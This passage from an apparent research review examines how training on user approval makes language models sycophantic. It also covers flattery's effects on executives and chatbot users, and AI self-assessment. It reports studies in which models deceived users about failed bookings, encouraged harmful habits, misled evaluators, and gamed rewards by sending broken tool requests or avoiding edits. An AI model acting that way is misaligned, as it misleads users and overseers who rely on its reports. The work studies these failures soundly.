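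Much of this preference was reasonable, because the gaps were often large when the user's claim was valid. The datasets differed most on invalid claims. When a user made an invalid claim about morality or personal relationships, the gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, 3.4 in the crowdworkers' dataset and −2.3 in Community Alignment. Whether human judges reward agreement with mistakes therefore depends on who is judging and what they have to judge.

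Even a preference for justified agreement could reinforce mistakes. If users are usually right, a reward model might learn to score agreement highly without checking whether the user is right. Bhattacharjee and colleagues raise this possibility but did not test it by training models on the datasets.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia used publicly available reward models to score answers to questions in which a user had expressed a mistaken belief. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the questions.

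In one experiment, researchers had a model write several answers to each question and kept the one that a reward model scored highest. Choosing from more answers made the result more sycophantic on questions where the reward model gave agreement higher scores, and less sycophantic on the rest. Training on approval can therefore correct some mistakes while reinforcing others.

Average scores can also mislead when training is strong. Shapira and colleagues point out that strong training favours the highest-scoring answers, so a few agreeable answers with extremely high scores can outweigh a general preference for correction.

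Sharma and colleagues found similarly mixed results when they followed the training of Anthropic's model Claude 2. As training went on, the model adjusted its feedback more to whether a user liked a piece of writing, and it became more likely to repeat a user's mistake about who had written a poem. But the model was already sycophantic when this stage began, so approval was not the only cause. Some kinds of sycophancy fell when they used Claude 2's reward model only to pick the best of up to 32 answers from another model.

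### Convincing answers that are still wrong

A judge with little time may approve of an answer because it sounds right. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether training on approval makes this worse. In one task, a small language model had to choose between two possible answers to a question about a long story and argue for its choice. Human evaluators, who had the story in front of them, then had three minutes to decide whether the choice was right.

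After the model was trained with a reward model based on Chatbot Arena votes, the evaluators approved of its answers 9.4 percentage points more often, although its accuracy had barely changed. On questions the model got wrong both before and after training, the evaluators accepted 46.7 per cent of its answers before training and 70.2 per cent after. The trained model had learned to cherry-pick or invent evidence for its choices.

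The experiment had serious problems, however. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined its code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* and found that the reward model never saw the stories. The program also cut the stories so short that the language model usually lacked the information it needed to answer. Under these conditions, the language model could learn to sound persuasive but had little chance of learning to answer correctly. Wen and colleagues replied that they had limited the information deliberately, because human judges often have limited information too.

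When Chandna and colleagues supplied the full stories, used a newer model and made some smaller changes, training raised accuracy from 49 to 72 per cent. They repeated only one of the three set-ups and did not use human evaluators, so they have not shown that the original effect on people was false. But the original experiment is weak evidence about ordinary training. It is more informative about cases where neither the judge nor the model has the facts, as can happen when a court discusses a distant war.

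### Learning from users' reactions

Users may be worse judges than paid raters, because a user who holds a mistaken belief is likely to approve of an answer that repeats it. Shapira and colleagues therefore conjecture that training produces more sycophancy when the person who asks the question also judges the answer, but they did not test this.

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes models trained on feedback from users simulated by other language models. In one task, the model tried to book something for a user, such as a flight, but the booking tool returned an error that the user could not see. Users tended to react badly when the model mentioned the error. After training, the model often claimed that the booking had succeeded or tried to talk the user out of the trip.

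This is unusually clear evidence for the reinforcement channel. The model had accurate information, since the error message was in its context, but it still gave a false answer.

In another task, simulated users talked to the model as they would to a therapist. Some were gullible and approved when it encouraged a harmful habit, such as drug use, while the rest gave more sensible feedback. Even when only 2 per cent of the users were gullible, the model learned to encourage them and gave everyone else appropriate advice. This can happen because training can push the model in different directions for any groups that it can tell apart, so sensible feedback from most users does not protect the gullible ones.

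Williams and colleagues also let a trained model write out its reasoning before it replied. The model nearly always justified its harmful advice as good for the user, although its training had not involved written reasoning. These justifications do not establish that a false belief caused the advice, because the training may have produced them too, and such reasoning is not a reliable record of how a model reaches its answer. Approval changed the model's behaviour in this experiment, but it is unclear whether the model's goals also changed.

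No real people took part, and the researchers built in the feedback that rewarded bad behaviour. The results show what a model can learn from users who give such feedback, but not how common those users are.

#### The GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update that made GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

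OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company considered these ratings useful, since a thumbs down usually means that something went wrong. But it believed that the new reward and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

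OpenAI's checks did not prevent the release of the sycophantic model. The model generally did well on standard tests, and a small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy at that stage and went ahead because of the positive signals from users. Those users were giving much the same kind of approval that had helped to train the model, so their reaction was a poor test of whether the approval was deserved.

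OpenAI had changed several things at once, including how the model used its memory of users, so it is unclear from this case how much of the flattery came from the ratings. Memory could have contributed to the flattery even without any change to the reward. In Bhattacharjee and colleagues' experiment with user profiles, inappropriate agreement rose in every model. The increase ranged from 0.3 percentage points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini, a smaller model from the same family as the one OpenAI had updated.

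#### Hearts and goodbyes

Meta ran a better-controlled test on its own chatbot, whose users can react to a message with a heart. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a reward model to predict these hearts. They then trained three versions of the chatbot, varying only the weight given to the reward model's predictions, and randomly assigned each user to one version.

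| | No weight on hearts | Moderate weight | Heavy weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in rate of hearts | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Change in helpfulness score | – | −4% | −16% |
| Messages containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The increases in hearts are relative to a starting rate of about one heart per 1,000 messages, so the heaviest training added roughly one heart for every 3,600 messages. The helpfulness score came from a separate reward model, which Meta had trained on the choices of expert raters.

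Approval can reinforce behavior that nobody meant to praise. Users often gave a heart when ending a pleasant conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to have received one. The model trained most heavily on hearts sometimes ended conversations for no reason and repeatedly said goodbye to a user who was typing gibberish. Both models trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the version without this training.

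The change was mostly in tone, with more cheerfulness and exclamation marks. Han and colleagues found that the reward model seemed poor at distinguishing factual answers from false ones. Training on its scores would therefore do little to correct a false answer in a warm tone.

#### A model that changes several times a day

Some developers now quickly retrain their models on live user reactions. The makers of the programming tool Cursor turn people's responses to its Composer model into rewards and use them to adjust the model's weights. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues reported in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (March 2026) that Cursor could release a new version of the model as often as every five hours.

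The method brought modest improvements in a comparison on live users. Composer's edits were 2.28 per cent more likely to remain in the user's code, and users sent 3.13 per cent fewer dissatisfied replies. Keeping an edit is probably a better sign of its quality than a heart, because a programmer who keeps faulty code will often run into the fault later.

Composer also learned to exploit gaps in the scoring. Cursor discarded any attempt in which the model sent a broken request to a tool, so Composer began sending broken requests on tasks it was likely to fail, which spared it a low score. It also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it could not lose points for code it had not written. Cursor started counting broken requests as failures, and it changed the reward for edits after monitoring showed that Composer was making fewer edits.

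Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes such tricks easier to catch, because real users complain when the model does not do its job. That seems right for a programmer who never gets the edit he asked for, but a user who is happy to have his mistaken belief confirmed has no reason to complain.

### Changing the reward

#### Checking outcomes

The most direct remedy is to reward answers for being right. In the opening example, suppose developers mix approval with a check that gives the right answer 1 and the wrong answer 0. If the check has a weight of *w* and approval has the rest, the advantage of the pleasing answer is

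0.2(1 − *w*) − *w* = 0.2 − 1.2*w*

This becomes negative once *w* is greater than one sixth. A reliable check that makes up a fairly small part of the reward can therefore still outweigh a moderate bias in approval.

A check that covers only part of the task is much less reliable. Wen and colleagues rewarded a model when a program it wrote passed its two easiest tests, which resembled the way their human evaluators checked code. Training raised the evaluators' approval rate by 14.3 percentage points, but the programs were barely more likely to pass the full set of tests. The evaluators' error rate rose from 31.3 to 45.7 per cent. Chandna and colleagues found that the study's code had cut off about a third of the programming problems, so the size of this effect is uncertain.

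Even thorough tests can reward cheating. To train its later model Composer 2.5, Cursor removed features from working software and rewarded the model for rebuilding them well enough to pass the tests. Cursor reports that creating such tasks on a large scale led the model to game the reward in unexpected ways as it became more skilled. Rewarding a model for cheating may also affect its behaviour on other tasks.

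#### Better judges

Many questions can't be checked automatically, so the quality of the judge matters a great deal. Sharma and colleagues instructed a model to agree with users' misconceptions, had it write 4,096 answers to each one and let different judges pick the best. On the hardest misconceptions, Claude 2's reward model picked a sycophantic answer about 75 per cent of the time. An ideal judge that always preferred the truth still picked a sycophantic answer about 25 per cent of the time, presumably because some sets contained no truthful answer.

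Judges also need the relevant facts. When Chandna and colleagues tested their newer model but again withheld most of each story, its accuracy stayed close to chance, compared with 72 per cent when both the model and the judge had the full text. The comparison does not show how much of the difference came from giving the judge the full text and how much from giving it to the model. Expert judges with unlimited time would be better still, but Wen and colleagues consider them too expensive for large-scale training.

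A simpler option is to prompt the reward model to favor honest answers. Sharma and colleagues began each conversation with an exchange in which the user asked for truthful answers and the assistant agreed. The reward model then selected less sycophantic answers than before, though it still did worse than the ideal judge.

An AI judge can have the same problem, because its instructions may reward agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues chose 20 admirable qualities that seemed likely to encourage sycophancy and had a model write grading instructions for each. The instructions for "supportiveness", for example, rewarded answers that validated the user's views. For each quality, they then trained one small model with a judge that favoured it and another with a judge that favoured its opposite.

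After 10 training steps, models trained to show the quality agreed inappropriately only 0.34 percentage points more often than their counterparts. After 1,000 steps, the gap was 2.95 points (39.9 per cent against 36.9 per cent), and it was still growing when training ended. The effect was modest even though the researchers had looked for qualities likely to produce it, and randomly chosen qualities shifted agreement in both directions.

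#### Penalising agreement

Developers could also subtract points when a model agrees with a false belief. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty that prevents training from increasing such agreement. In the opening example it is 0.2, equal to the advantage that the pleasing answer had. This penalty doesn't improve the model, though. If the model gave the wrong answer half the time before training, it will still do so afterwards.

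They did not train a model with this penalty, but they cite earlier work by Papadatos and Freedman in which a penalty for agreement reduced sycophancy when a program picked the best of several answers. The main difficulty is that the penalty has to apply only when the user is wrong, which requires a way to determine whether the user is wrong. A penalty for all agreement would also penalize a model for accepting a valid correction.

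Penalties and filters can also teach a model to hide a fault. Williams and colleagues used another AI system to filter out training conversations it judged harmful. In the booking task, this stopped the model from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, but the model learned to steer users away from booking instead, which is harder to detect. Adding standard safety examples did little to help with the therapy conversations, even when those examples made up to three quarters of the training data. The examples did improve the model's results on public tests for sycophancy and toxic language, so the model looked safer than it was.

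Users may also object to less flattering models. Surge AI, which supplies human evaluations, reports that when GPT-5 replaced older models in ChatGPT in August 2025, some users complained that it was stiff and robotic and that GPT-4o had been more human and engaging. These users may have missed GPT-4o's warmth rather than its flattery, but a company that watches its approval ratings could have trouble telling the two apart.

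OpenAI said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the withdrawn update, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. This should help if people eventually notice that flattering advice has served them badly. But long-term measures can also favour a pleasing model. Han and colleagues found that when the share of messages receiving hearts on a user's first day was 10 percentage points higher, the odds that the user was still active in the second week were 8 per cent higher. This is only a correlation, but it suggests a model trained to bring people back might learn some of the same habits as one trained to collect hearts.

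## What flattery does to a leader's self-image

Training on approval can make a model repeat a mistake whether or not the model represents anything about itself. Writers on flattered rulers have usually worried instead that praise makes a person think too well of himself. The Greek essayist Plutarch argued in *Quomodo adulator ab amico internoscatur* ("How to Tell a Flatterer from a Friend") that self-love makes everyone his own first and greatest flatterer. Someone who already admires himself is happy to let an outsider confirm his opinion.

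On this view, vanity comes first and the flatterer exploits it. That makes the harm hard to measure, because if vain people attract more flattery, flattered people will be vainer than average even if the flattery had no effect on them.

### Why people believe compliments that onlookers doubt

In *The slime effect*, Vonk (1998) found that onlookers thought someone extremely dislikeable and "slimy" if he was pleasant to his superiors and unpleasant to his subordinates. They also suspected an ulterior motive when someone was pleasant to superiors.

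Park and colleagues, who review work by Vonk and others, note that people readily recognise flattery of someone else but are less cynical about compliments to themselves. In a 2002 paper, Vonk called such trusting interpretations self-serving, since it is nicer to think that an admirer is sincere than that he wants something. People are also less critical of a message that reflects well on them, and they search their memories for past successes that support it.

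Onlookers are not always right, however. According to research described by the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST, 2016), hearing someone else receive a compliment provokes envy, so onlookers dislike the flatterer at first even if he seems sincere. But in two experiments by Cavazza and Guidetti, both the audience and outside observers thought better of a fictitious political candidate when he praised the audience.

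Flattery can influence even people who see through it. In 2010 Elaine Chan and Jaideep Sengupta showed people a new department store's advertisement that praised the reader's sense of style. Scientific American's *Flattery Will Get You Far* reports that participants overwhelmingly recognised the praise as a sales technique. Their implicit attitudes, or gut reactions, to the store were still more favourable than their considered opinions, and better predicted whether they expected to shop there. Medical Economics adds that the 55 students studied still rated the store more highly a few days later.

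The flattery had more effect on people who had just written about a part of their personality they wanted to change than on people who had written about a trait they valued. Plutarch's remedy for flattery was to give up self-love and consider one's own failings, as Alexander the Great did when his need for sleep and sex reminded him that he was mortal. In the experiment, however, thinking about a failing made people easier to flatter, perhaps because they wanted to feel better. But a short writing exercise is very different from the lasting self-knowledge Plutarch recommended.

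Chan and Sengupta measured people's opinions of the store, not of themselves. Their results help explain why flatterers get what they want, but a ruler could grow fond of a courtier without becoming more conceited.

### A survey of 451 chief executives

The most detailed evidence about leaders comes from Park and colleagues. In January 2001 they surveyed the chief executives of 1,350 American companies with sales of more than $100 million, and 572 replied. They analysed 451 of these, excluding those who left their jobs within three years and those for whom too few directors replied. They also heard from 3,135 people in a position to flatter the executives.

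Over the previous year, the average colleague had paid the chief executive 3.64 compliments that slightly exaggerated the executive's insight into a strategic issue, and had agreed 3.31 times with a strategic opinion of the executive's that the colleague did not completely share. Park et al. had contacted about 13 such colleagues for each chief executive who replied. If those who ignored the survey flattered as often as those who answered it, a typical chief executive received roughly one exaggerated compliment a week.

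The executives' counts of compliments about their strategic insight closely matched their colleagues' counts of exaggerated ones. If both counts are accurate, most of that praise was exaggerated.

For most of the chief executives, subordinates were a small share of the flatterers. The rest were mainly managers at other companies and directors of firms where the chief executive sat on the board. The results were similar when Park and colleagues left the subordinates out. Boyer's *Warning to CEOs*, an article from the business school where Stern worked, mistakenly describes the flatterers as subordinates.

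In the article, Stern advises leaders to seek candid opinions from people who don't depend on them for their jobs. The survey gives this some support, since chief executives who sought strategic advice from people who were not their friends tended to change strategy more. But a director at another company who doesn't depend on a chief executive for a job may still want the executive's recommendation for a board seat.

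#### From praise to overconfidence

To measure self-enhancement, Park and colleagues asked the chief executives to compare their own strategic judgement and leadership with those of other chief executives, on a scale from "well below average" to "perhaps the best". The chief executives' own colleagues rated them on the same scale. A chief executive who rated himself higher than his colleagues did counted as self-enhancing.

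Executives who were flattered more tended to be more self-enhancing, but the relationship was modest. The correlation was 0.24, so differences in flattery account for about 6 per cent of the differences in self-enhancement.

The colleagues who supplied the ratings were also the flatterers, which could make flattery and self-enhancement correlate even if praise had no effect. A colleague with a low private opinion of an executive has to exaggerate more to praise him, and the colleague's low rating also widens the gap that counts as self-enhancement. But colleagues' private ratings had almost no correlation with how much they flattered (−0.03), so the flattered executives really did rate themselves higher.

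#### From overconfidence to a failing strategy

Park and colleagues then measured how much each company changed its strategy over the next two years, looking at its range of products and how it divided its money among advertising, research, equipment and so on. Self-enhancing chief executives changed strategy less, especially when their companies were doing worse than competitors. Park and colleagues suggest that an overconfident executive blames poor results on the economy or on managers who carried out his plan badly.

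Companies that changed less also performed worse later, and poor performance made the chief executive more likely to be fired. In companies that were already doing badly, a one-standard-deviation increase in flattery raised the likelihood of dismissal by 64 per cent, for example from 10 per cent to about 16 per cent. This figure depends on a long chain of estimated effects, and the statistical evidence for the whole chain is weaker than for the link between flattery and self-enhancement.

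### Whether flattered executives missed the bad news

Flattery might keep a failing strategy in place because flatterers hide bad news. To check this, Park's team asked chief executives and their colleagues how often the colleagues had given the executive positive, negative or neutral information about the company's performance, how well it was carrying out its strategy, its competitors and its industry. The team also asked about information on what investors and other outsiders thought of the company's leadership. The two groups largely agreed in their answers.

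Flattered executives received just as much negative news as the others. The link between flattery and failure to change strategy also remained strong when Park and colleagues controlled for how much news of each kind the executives had received.

So these executives heard the bad news and carried on, unlike the ruler whose courtiers never mention his defeats. A count of bad reports does not show how serious each one was or how gently the colleague put it. Still, the check is good evidence against the simplest version of the false-information channel, in which a leader fails because nobody tells him what is going wrong.

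False information may still play a part, because praise is information about ability. A chief executive whose peers keep telling him that he has excellent judgement is hearing it from people who ought to know. If he believes them, his high opinion of himself may be a reasonable conclusion from false testimony. When colleagues pretend to agree with his strategy, they also give him false evidence about the strategy, which the count of news reports may not include.

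Two other results suggest the executives treated praise as evidence. Favourable press coverage seemed to predict failure to change strategy, but this relationship disappeared once Park et al. accounted for flattery from the executives' colleagues. They suggest that chief executives respect the opinions of other business leaders more than those of journalists. If the executives had simply enjoyed praise, they would presumably have enjoyed it from newspapers too.

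Among companies doing badly, flattery was also more strongly linked to an unchanged strategy when colleagues used subtler methods, such as presenting a compliment as a request for advice. We would expect this if a compliment affects an executive only when he believes it.

But vanity could still have influenced what the executives believed. Park and colleagues argue that people who hear the same opinion from several colleagues overestimate how widely it is shared, especially when it flatters them. In that case, the executive has misleading evidence and gives it too much weight because he likes it. Researchers could help separate these two errors by telling some executives which compliments were exaggerated, then checking whether their opinions of themselves fell.

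### Whether the flattery came first

Park and colleagues could not assign flattery at random in their survey, so Plutarch's point about vanity applies: conceited executives may both invite praise and refuse to change their plans. The results were much the same when they controlled for an earlier measure of self-enhancement, which they had for 313 of the executives. Controlling for narcissism and need for deference made no difference either. High-status executives were also no more likely than others to start conversations with low-status colleagues, who had the most to gain from flattering them.

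These checks make it less likely that vanity explains everything, but some unmeasured difference between the executives still could. The executives all ran American companies, and the changes in strategy all took place between 2001 and 2003. Park and colleagues acknowledge that the results may not apply in countries where people are less inclined to overrate themselves.

Even if flattery caused the failure to change strategy, an inflated self-image may explain only a small part of it. Greater flattery went with less strategic change (a correlation of −0.29), and so did greater self-enhancement (−0.26). If flattery affected strategy only by raising self-enhancement, its correlation with strategic change should be roughly the product of the two steps:

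0.24 × (−0.26) ≈ −0.06

The actual figure is almost five times as large. Park and colleagues' main model has no direct path from flattery to strategy, so it cannot show where the rest comes from. Some executives may have kept a strategy because colleagues applauded it (reinforcement) or because they took feigned agreement as evidence that it was working (false information). This calculation is rough because it pools all the companies, and self-image may matter more in those that were doing badly.

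The harm in this study is also to judgement. Park and colleagues measured spending, products, financial results and dismissals, but not whether flattered executives became more dishonest or treated their employees worse.

### People flattered by chatbots

Researchers can randomly assign people to flattering chatbots, but these experiments mostly involve ordinary people and short conversations. In the first experiment by Rathje and colleagues, 1,083 Americans discussed gun control with an agreeable chatbot, a disagreeable one or one with no special instructions, or discussed cats and dogs instead. Tech Policy Press reports that the agreeable chatbot made people's attitudes 2.68 percentage points more extreme and raised their certainty by 4.04 points. The chatbot with no special instructions did not make attitudes significantly more extreme. A second experiment, with 1,019 people, extended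 the research to abortion, immigration and healthcare, according to Hedrih.

It is less clear why the agreeable chatbots also raised people's ratings of their own intelligence and empathy. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* contrasts the effects of facts and validation on people's attitudes and enjoyment, but not on their self-ratings. People may have enjoyed the validation and felt better about themselves in general, or they may have reasoned that having so many facts on their side meant they were clever.

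People also saw the agreeable chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeable ones as highly biased. This resembles the difference between targets of flattery and onlookers, since someone who thinks a flatterer is neutral has little reason to discount the praise.

A later study gives only limited support to the finding about certainty. Naveed and Fain found that people's confidence in their opinions rose by an average of 0.38 points on a five-point scale after they talked to a chatbot, but the rise did not differ significantly between flattering and objective chatbots. They measured confidence in particular opinions, so they did not test the result about intelligence and empathy.

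#### Feeling in the right

Cheng and colleagues studied how flattery affects the way people treat others. In two experiments, participants imagined a dispute in which an online community had judged them to be in the wrong, then read a reply that supported or criticised their actions. In the third, participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a supportive or critical chatbot for eight turns. The table gives the difference between the supportive and critical versions on scales from 1 to 7.

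| Experiment | Participants | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, with a warm or neutral tone | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined dispute, with a reply said to come from a person or an AI system | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Real dispute, discussed in a live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

Cheng and colleagues reported the first and third experiments in a 2025 preprint and added the second for the version published in *Science* in March 2026. The second experiment repeated the imagined disputes with new participants, and the effect was similar but somewhat smaller. The effects were smallest for real disputes, perhaps because people already had firm views about their own conflicts.

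Participants also wrote to the other person in the dispute. Seventy-five per cent of those who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 per cent of those who had received support. Writing to the other person is closer to real behaviour than giving a rating on a scale, but Cheng and colleagues treated the result as exploratory.

The experiments compared support only with criticism, without a neutral condition, because Cheng and colleagues found that people often read a neutral reply as mild approval. The differences in the table could therefore come from support making people surer of themselves, criticism making them less sure, or both. The comparison probably exaggerates the effect of praise alone, but it is still useful because a chief executive surrounded by flatterers receives praise in place of criticism.

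Information may again explain part of the effect. The supportive replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view, so readers had less reason to think they had done wrong. A warm tone did not significantly change how right people felt they were, and it did not matter whether they thought the reply came from a person or an AI system. Support had more effect on people who thought their adviser was objective, as we would expect if they treated its approval as evidence.

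Dan Jurafsky, the study's senior author, goes further, saying that flattery makes users "more self-centered, more morally dogmatic" without their realising it (Stanford, 2026). The experiments show that people became surer of themselves in a moral dispute and less willing to apologise. But each participant considered only one dispute, and "dogmatic" suggests a lasting trait that would affect others too.

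Neither these experiments nor those by Rathje and colleagues show that thinking more highly of themselves makes people less willing to repair a conflict. An experimenter could test this by flattering people about something unrelated, such as their taste in music, and then asking about a quarrel with a friend. If they became less willing to apologise, missing information about the quarrel could not be the reason.

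Longer exposure to flattery may have other effects. Ibrahim (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, reports that the effect in the title develops over time. When people could choose a style, most preferred a flattering AI system because it made them feel most understood, not because it gave better advice. This may be a separate harm from an inflated self-image, since someone could come to prefer such a system to their friends without thinking any better of themselves.

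#### Grand claims in long conversations

Some chatbot users receive far more praise than any experiment has given people. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) covers 391,562 messages from the chats of 19 people who said that chatbots had harmed them psychologically. The chatbots attributed grand significance to the user or the user's ideas in 37.5 per cent of their messages. One told a user that their insight was the kind that becomes "multibillion-dollar IP". In 3.6 per cent of messages, the chatbot claimed that other people admired the user or soon would.

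Many of these users developed very high opinions of themselves or their work. Nine had pseudoscientific theories, such as a way to travel faster than light, and four felt they had supernatural powers. One tried to found a church and wrote at length as a prophet. When a chatbot attributed grand significance to a user, the rest of the conversation tended to be longer, so these users may have received even more praise.

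Researchers cannot tell from the logs whether the praise caused the delusions. Many participants came from a support group for people harmed by chatbots, and Moore and colleagues had no comparison group of people who received similar praise and stayed well. Someone who already thinks he is a prophet may also lead a chatbot to agree with him. The percentages are approximate because an AI model labelled the messages, and its labels matched the majority view of human reviewers for about 78 per cent of a sample.

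A delusion can also begin without vanity. Some of the simulated users in Chandra and colleagues' model became certain of a falsehood even though they had no self-image to inflate. A user who believes he has discovered faster-than-light travel may have started with a modest opinion of himself and raised it only because a chatbot told him his equations worked.

Some of the users also had violent thoughts. One believed that OpenAI was committing genocide against sentient AI systems and that its employees therefore had to be killed. This user's moral values may not have changed, since someone who had always thought it right to use force to stop a genocide could reach the same conclusion once they believed one was happening.

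## Whether an AI system without an ego has a self-image that praise can distort

People usually explain susceptibility to flattery by the ego, and it isn't obvious that a language model has one. But "ego" can mean at least three things. It can mean a felt need for esteem, as when a general is hurt that nobody mentions his siege. It can mean a drive that makes admiration rewarding, so that he keeps doing whatever people admire. Or it can mean a self-model, such as his estimate of how often he is right, which affects what he does next.

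An inflated self-model can spoil a system's judgement even if the system has no feelings about its ability and doesn't seek admiration. Suppose a ship's navigation program estimates that port is 10 miles away, while a radio beacon indicates 20. If the program weights the two equally, it will settle on 15 miles. If someone has set it to give its own estimate nine times as much weight as the beacon, it will settle on 11, and it will go on discounting the beacon however often the beacon is right.

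The flattered ruler who stayed 86 per cent sure of himself after bad news made much the same mistake. But a self-model doesn't explain why a ruler would seek out flatterers or punish his critics. Both seem to require a drive or a feeling. An inflated self-model also need not change anyone's goals, as with the navigation program, whose goal is still to reach port.

Whether any AI system feels anything is an open question, and this part of the self-image channel does not depend on the answer.

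### Approval Reward

In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2025) theorizes that the drive comes from an innate mechanism in the human brain, which he calls Approval Reward. The mechanism makes it pleasant when someone we are dealing with feels good about us, and it also responds when we only imagine what that person would think. He suggests this happens thousands of times a day and is the source of pride. For example, someone saving for a car may enjoy saving long before he has the car, because he can picture his friends admiring his discipline.

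This would make the effect of flattery last longer. The ruler who valued applause at 0.3 switched to the better plan as soon as the court stopped applauding. But if imagining the applause is worth 0.25 to him, his own plan is still worth 0.65 and the better one only 0.6, so he will keep his own plan even when nobody applauds.

Approval Reward could also affect goals. Byrnes argues that the desires people endorse in themselves are mostly those that would impress their friends and idols. If so, a ruler whose idols are conquerors may come to endorse a desire for conquest in himself.

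Byrnes does not think ordinary reinforcement learning produces anything like this. Suppose a programmer secretly presses a reward button whenever she notices her robot following a rule. He predicts that the robot will acquire a "desire to be noticed following the rules" rather than pride in following them, and may break them when nobody is looking. The button depends on what the programmer sees the robot do, whereas Byrnes thinks Approval Reward responds to people's thoughts and so can reward them when they are alone. Programmers would have to build such a mechanism deliberately, and Byrnes says nobody yet knows how.

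Byrnes concedes that language models already show some of the behaviour that Approval Reward produces in people, because they learn by imitating human writing. A model could write like a proud person without any mechanism that rewards pride. He takes no position on whether the imitation would last as language models become more capable, and he doesn't expect them to lead to human-level general AI.

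His theory is also speculative. The brain cells that he thinks produce Approval Reward are hypothetical, and his claim about the robot is a prediction, not an experimental result. Developers could score a model's written reasoning as well as its actions, which would bring the reward a little closer to depending on thoughts. Training a language model on one kind of outward behaviour also sometimes changes much more than that behaviour, which we would not expect from the robot example.

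If Byrnes is right about ordinary training, an AI system would probably not crave praise the way a vain ruler does, but it could still have a self-model that praise distorts.

### What models can say about themselves

Models can sometimes describe traits they acquired in training. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) summarises experiments in which Betley and colleagues trained models on examples of a behaviour without naming it. A model trained on insecure computer code could later state, "The code I write is insecure."

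*Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff, 2026) tested whether such self-descriptions change when the behaviour does. The researchers trained three sizes of GPT-4.1 on either 800 wrong answers to trivia questions or 6,000 pieces of insecure code. Both kinds of training made the models more harmful in general, for instance more abusive. The researchers then retrained the models on correct answers or secure code. At each stage the models rated themselves on scales such as good to evil and honest to dishonest, where 0 is best and 1 is worst. The average rating was 0.04 at the start, 0.53 after the bad training and 0.19 after the retraining.

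But the trivia models' self-ratings are hard to interpret, because a model that has learned to give wrong answers might call itself evil just because that is the wrong answer. This explanation fits the code models less well, and they also rated themselves as more harmful, though by a smaller amount than the trivia models did.

The self-ratings also recovered faster than the behaviour. Retraining lowered the trivia models' average rating of their own harmfulness from 0.62 to 0.14, but it lowered the harmfulness of their worst answers only from 0.71 to 0.43. The self-ratings and the harmful answers therefore had at least partly separate causes.

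Without such special training, models seem to know little about themselves in particular. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, asked 12 models to predict their own behaviour in nine kinds of test, then compared the predictions with what the models did. One test measured how often a model gave up a correct answer when a user objected. Llama 3.3 70B wrongly predicted that it would never do so in any subject.

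| What the researchers used to predict a model's behaviour | Average correlation with its behaviour |
|---|---|
| Its prediction about itself, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| Its prediction about itself, after seeing the exact questions | 0.24 |
| Its prediction about capable AI agents in general, after seeing the exact questions | 0.28 |
| Other models' predictions about themselves, after seeing the exact questions | 0.35 |
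| How other models actually behaved | 0.53 |

So a model describing itself is mostly describing AI systems in general. The most advanced models did not do detectably better.

Praise might still distort a self-model that is generic or wrong, and the models' predictions about themselves already tended to be flattering. On tests where a high score meant harmful behaviour, models that had only a description of the situation predicted rates about 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. On a test of ability, they predicted higher scores for themselves. Blandfort and Pawar added this comparison after seeing their results, so it deserves less weight than the planned ones. *Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?* (2025) found a similar bias across 24 models, which rated their own altruism at 77.5 per cent but acted altruistically 65.6 per cent of the time. Neither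 study shows that praise caused the bias. The models may have learned it from how people describe themselves or how companies describe their products.

A flattering self-description might also be only a way of talking. It counts as a self-model only if it affects what the system does. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji, 2025) provides some evidence that it can. The researchers gave models a list of good and bad words and had them write one of two names, such as GPT or Gemini, beside each. Some models seemed unable to identify themselves when used through a programming interface without information about their identity, so the researchers could tell them which model they were.

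| What the instructions told GPT-4o | Choices that favoured GPT over Gemini |
|---|---|
| Nothing about its identity | 53% |
| That it was ChatGPT | 94% |
| That it was Gemini | 0.2% |

Models favoured the system they were told they were, even when the label was false or the system was an invented one called Kingo. Lehr and colleagues report that the bias extended to judgements of job candidates and AI technologies. One sentence in the context was enough to produce it, without a history of admiration or a change to the weights. But liking one's own name is different from overrating one's own judgement, and the experiments did not involve praise.

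Estimates of ability matter more for the self-image channel. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) reports that models were overconfident about tasks they had not yet attempted. In one experiment, they chose which tasks to accept when failure was penalized. Their choices were roughly rational given their confidence, so their results depended mainly on how accurate that confidence was.

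For example, suppose success earns 1 point, failure costs 2, and a model would succeed half the time but thinks it would succeed 80 per cent of the time:

what the model expects = 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 2 = 0.4

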